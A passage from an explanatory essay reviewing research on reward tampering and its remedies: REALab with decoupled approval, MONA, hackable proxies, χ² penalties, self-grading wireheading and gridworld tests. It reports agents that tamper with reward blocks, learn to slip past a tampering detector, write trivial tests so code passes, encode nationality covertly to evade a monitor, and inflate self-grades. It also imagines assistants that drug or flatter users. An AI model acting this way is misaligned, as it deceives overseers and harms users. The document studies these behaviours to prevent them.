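In an ordinary simulation, an agent cannot tamper with its reward because no action affects the channel that delivers it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removes that channel from a three-dimensional simulated world. The distance between two blocks on the floor encodes the score, and the agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving one block falsifies the next score, while moving the other falsifies every later one. The blocks stand for any source of feedback, including a person. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that makes its user dependent on addictive games because her wishes then become easier to predict and satisfy.

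Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, trained several agents in this world. The task was to collect small apples worth 1 point each, then a large apple worth 10 that ended the episode. The agent trained with standard reinforcement learning ignored the apples and went straight to the blocks. It tampered in 78 per cent of episodes and earned an average of 1 real point.

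Punishing the tampering didn't help. The researchers trained a network to detect it, and the network caught all the tampering by a standard agent it hadn't been trained on. They then trained a new agent with a penalty whenever the detector indicated tampering, and ended the episode when the indication was strong. The new agent eventually learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. It tampered in 84 per cent of episodes, and in 46 per cent it did so without triggering the cut-off.

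### Asking about one action and taking another

The first step in decoupled approval is to have the supervisor score how good an action seems overall, including its likely consequences, instead of how things are going now. The agent then only needs to choose the action with the highest score at each step. Because it doesn't plan ahead, it has no reason to cross the room to reach the blocks. But if it is already next to a block, it still gains by grabbing it.

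To remove that gain, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one of them, a, and asks the supervisor about the other, k. Training then makes the adjustment

Δθ = α × d × ∇ log π(k | s)

where d is the approval that arrives, which the action a may have corrupted. This is the policy-gradient rule from the joke example, except that it adjusts the probability of the action the agent asked about.

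Suppose the household assistant can tell a joke, which its user scores at 0.6, or hold up a photograph, which she scores at 0. Holding up the photograph also adds 1 to any score recorded on that step. Under ordinary training, the joke earns 0.6 and the photograph earns 1, so training strengthens the photograph. If the assistant instead uses decoupled approval and holds up the photograph on one step in ten, the extra point is added one time in ten whatever the assistant asks about. Questions about jokes then average 0.7 and questions about photographs average 0.1. The joke stays 0.6 ahead however often the assistant holds up the photograph.

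Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds whenever tampering adds the same amount to the score of every action the agent might ask about. Their agents produced these results:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Real points per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
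| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with the secure channel had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6 per cent probably reflects accidental knocks. The better of the decoupled agents matched that figure. Short-sighted approval accounted for most of the reduction in tampering, and decoupling removed much of what remained.

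These results depend on an excellent supervisor, a neural network that the researchers had trained with access to the true rewards. It answered questions over roughly 100 million steps. A person could answer only a tiny fraction of those questions, and would have to judge actions that never happened.

For the household assistant, decoupled approval protects the sensor and the reward function against tampering that raises all scores equally. It also offers some protection against tampering with the user. If a euphoric drug makes her score everything one point higher, the assistant gains no advantage by drugging her. But a drug might make her approve of drugs in particular. Uesato and colleagues call giving her such a drug a self-aggrandising action. Suppose the drug adds 1 only to her score for drugging. If the effect lasts one step, jokes score higher on average until the assistant drugs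 her on more than 60 per cent of steps. If the effect is permanent, a single accidental dose is enough to make drugging score higher, because she prefers the drug every time she is asked afterwards.

### Rewarding a step before its results arrive

The name MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed it to stop plans in which an early step sets up a later cheat. Ordinary training gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it. MONA gives it credit only for

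rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can think as far ahead as she likes, but she must not base her judgement on what actually happened afterwards.

If the photograph is on a table, the assistant has to fetch it before holding it up. Fetching it makes nobody smile, but ordinary training would credit that step with the long run of 1s that follows. Under MONA, the reward for fetching it depends only on the overseer's opinion of that step. MONA doesn't help if the photograph is already in the assistant's hand, since holding it up takes one step and is rewarded immediately.

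The closest experiment to this uses a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going in, so an agent that leaves the camera unblocked can score only once. An agent can also block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. Agents that optimised far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended.

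The researchers then made the overseer's judgement less reliable by adding random errors. When the errors were large, an agent that looked only one step ahead could fail at the task and needed a longer horizon to succeed. The cheating returned when the horizon was too long, but some intermediate horizon still gave good performance without it. The original judgements came from a policy that already did the task properly, which is a generous assumption about an overseer.

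Two further experiments used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that is weak by current standards. In one, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received reward for correct tests, even if they covered very little of the problem. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass. Under MONA, it received less measured reward but wrote code that did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

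In the other experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the rewritten text. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its rewrite. It summarised the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not detect this. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

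MONA failed when the overseer's judgement depended on results. The researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the outcome as the approval score. The model being trained soon learned to convey nationality to the copy through its tone. This seriously limits MONA's use in an assistant serving a real person, because people naturally judge advice by its results.

MONA limits performance because an agent trained with it can't learn a good plan that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They think MONA isn't worth this loss in performance for current systems and recommend better monitoring instead.

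MONA protects the sensor and the reward function against cheats that take several steps. It also gives the person some protection, because an assistant gets no credit for smiles that come after a month of isolating its user from her friends. But the researchers' analysis shows that the agent still gains by making the overseer think well of its current step. Flattery needs only one step, and the researchers say MONA can't solve it.

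### Why a simpler goal is rarely a safe one

Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) that designers can almost never find a proxy reward that is safe to optimise as hard as possible. They call a proxy hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the latter. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the robot can't make this mistake as long as it doesn't leave to chance whether it cleans each room.

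A robot that sometimes acts at random can raise its proxy score while leaving its owner worse off. If it always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, it scores an average of 0.5 points on the proxy and 1.5 on its owner's measure. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, it scores 1 point on both, so its proxy score rises and its owner's falls.

Skalse and colleagues show that, when every policy is allowed, including those that act at random, a proxy is safe in this sense only in trivial cases. Either it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards has the same value for every policy. A count of smiles won't rank all the ways of treating a person exactly by how well they serve her interests, so it is hackable. But the theorem proves only that a harmful change exists, and training may never find it.

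### A penalty for unfamiliar situations

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a less demanding standard. It starts with a trusted policy, such as ordinary human driving, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations that policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the trusted policy. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for good traffic while people drive normally, but self-driving cars that optimise it can block motorway slip roads, so that traffic already on the motorway moves faster while other drivers wait indefinitely.

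The researchers prove a lower limit on how much a new policy improves the true reward. If r is the correlation, and all gains are in standard deviations under the trusted policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how much more often the new policy produces combinations of situation and action than the trusted policy does. It equals each combination's frequency under the new policy divided by its frequency under the trusted policy, minus 1, averaged over the new policy's steps.

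Suppose smiles have a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real interests under the trusted policy, which jokes on half its steps. If a new policy jokes on 60 per cent of steps and is otherwise the same, χ² is 0.04 and the subtracted term is 0.12, so any rise in smiles of more than 0.12 standard deviations guarantees a real improvement. Now suppose the trusted policy has a photograph in front of the lens on one step in 10,000, and the new policy has one there on every step. χ² is then 9,999 and the subtracted term is about 60. Raising the average reward from 0.6 to 1 gains only about 0.8 standard deviations, so the formula does not guarantee an improvement.

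A developer can apply this by subtracting a penalty based on χ² from the proxy during training. Chatbot developers already use a related penalty, but theirs compares only the probabilities of actions, not the situations those actions lead to. In a simulation of diabetes care, giving slightly less insulin each time kept the actions close to the trusted policy while pushing glucose levels far outside the healthy range. An assistant could similarly discourage its user a little each day from seeing friends.

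Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in five environments. The scores below are true rewards, so higher is better, and those for traffic and glucose are in thousands:

| Environment | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | Usual penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
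| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The tomato environment directly tests input tampering. A robot is supposed to water the plants, but it can also stand in a spot where every plant appears watered. Optimising the proxy alone cut actual watering by more than half, while adding the χ² penalty increased it. The chatbot result is weaker evidence about people, because a larger reward model stood in for what users wanted.

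The table reports each method at its best penalty strength, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true reward. A developer who doesn't know the true reward has to estimate r some other way. For happiness, that would mean studying how well smiles track people's interests in ordinary life before the assistant starts to influence them.

In principle, this penalty can protect every link in the chain, because it discourages unusual situations wherever they arise. But it protects the person only if the system's description of a situation includes the relevant facts about her. If the description contains only camera images, a user who smiles because she has friends may look the same as one who smiles because she has forgotten them. And if the trusted policy already flatters people, further flattery will look familiar, so the penalty may not discourage it.

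### When a model marks its own work

Many training methods use a model's judgement of its own answers. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* gives a condition under which this makes cheating the best policy. The condition is that rewards can't exceed 1, honest work earns at most some amount q below 1, and the agent can always take an action that sets the reward to 1. That action beats any honest one by at least 1 − q, however much the agent values the future. A model whose reward is the grade it gives itself meets the condition, because it can always give itself full marks.

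The researchers trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. When the models' rewards came from grades they gave themselves, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With an external grader, both were about 0.20. Mistral also inflated its arithmetic grades but still answered about 75 per cent of the problems correctly, so a model can learn a task while cheating on it.

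A third version isolated the effect of controlling the reward: the models still graded themselves, but an external score set the reward. This cut the gap between self-grade and accuracy on summaries by about two fifths, from about 0.92 to 0.55. On the other tasks, the gap was close to zero or negative. The remaining inflation on summaries was overconfidence, which this training could not correct because the reward no longer depended on the grade. The accuracy measure may also exaggerate the gap, since it compares the wording with a reference summary and can give a low score to a good summary in different words.

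On Turner's account, training could inflate the grades like this even if the models never learned to pursue reward. Separating the grades from the reward protects the reward function because the model can no longer change it. If a developer then lets the user set the grade, the model could instead raise it by influencing her.

### Language models in the old test worlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is a set of nine small test environments. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) rebuilt it as text for language models and showed four of them the grid and the available actions without describing the goal. In the tomato environment, GPT-5-mini got an observed score of 13.26 but a real score of 3.41, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both measures.

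This looks like sensor tampering, but a model that doesn't know its task might stand in the wrong place without trying to deceive anyone. The researchers tested that explanation in another environment, where a boat should complete laps but can earn points by moving back and forth over one arrow. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its real score from −9 to 22. Another version of Qwen reached 48 without any instructions, so the instruction closed only part of the gap. Still, the 31-point improvement suggests that ambiguity explains much of that model's failure.

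An agent can also score well for the wrong reason. In an environment that tests whether an agent accepts being switched off, a Qwen model achieved a nearly perfect real score by walking into the interruption tile. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, in four of the environments, excluding the tomato environment. In the boat race, the two larger models had an observed score of about 22 and a real score near zero, when completing laps would have earned about 50. More precise credit for individual steps, prompts to explore and a longer memory did not fix the specification failures. Neither did a small bonus for random behaviour, and a larger bonus made the models incoherent.

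The researchers' explanation is that competent models immediately find the nearest source of points and never try the intended behaviour, so training has nothing better to strengthen. An overseer who scored each step in advance, as in MONA, could mark down the shortcut. That would be worth trying in these environments, since the fixes the researchers tested were general improvements to training and weren't designed to prevent tampering.

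### What a convincing test would have to show

Programs supplied the feedback in all of these experiments, so none tested what happens when an agent can change a real person. None of the remedies can protect the pianist from a machine that removes her ambition if she endorses the change and nobody else can see it. If her approval trains the machine, decoupled approval will pass on the views of the person she has become. Under MONA, the machine gets no reward for her later contentment, but it is still rewarded for the change if she can be talked into approving it beforehand. The χ² penalty can count the change as unusual only if it shows up in the system's records.

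A convincing test on a capable model would first have to show that the model can tamper. Developers could train one copy with the remedy and another without it, and give both the same opportunities to tamper. If the untreated copy never tampers, the treated copy's good behaviour is no evidence for the remedy. The opportunities should include both one-step and multi-step cheats, and some should be new to both copies. Training should also continue long after tampering seems to have stopped, because the agent in REALab took time to learn how to evade its detector.

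Testing a remedy for rare tampering takes many trials. Anthropic's model edited its reward about once in 730 attempts. Researchers would need to see about 2,200 attempts without tampering from a treated model to be 95 per cent confident that it tampered less often.

The researchers would need a measure of real success that plays no part in training or in choosing the strength of a penalty. They would also need to know why the model behaved well, since it might not have realised it could tamper, or might have suspected a test. Giving two copies of the model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards, as Højmark and colleagues did, could show whether good behaviour depends on those beliefs. The model with the remedy should also do the task about as well as an honest copy without it, because a remedy fails if it reduces tampering only by making the model useless.

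Testing a remedy for an assistant rewarded for happiness would have to involve people. Researchers could add the remedy to the three-month trial of taste in films, giving one group a treated chatbot and another an untreated one. The trial would show that the remedy works only if the untreated chatbot caused lasting changes that raised its own ratings, and the treated one caused fewer of these changes while remaining as useful. Usefulness would be judged by evaluators who had never used either chatbot, and by the participants six months after they stopped using theirs.
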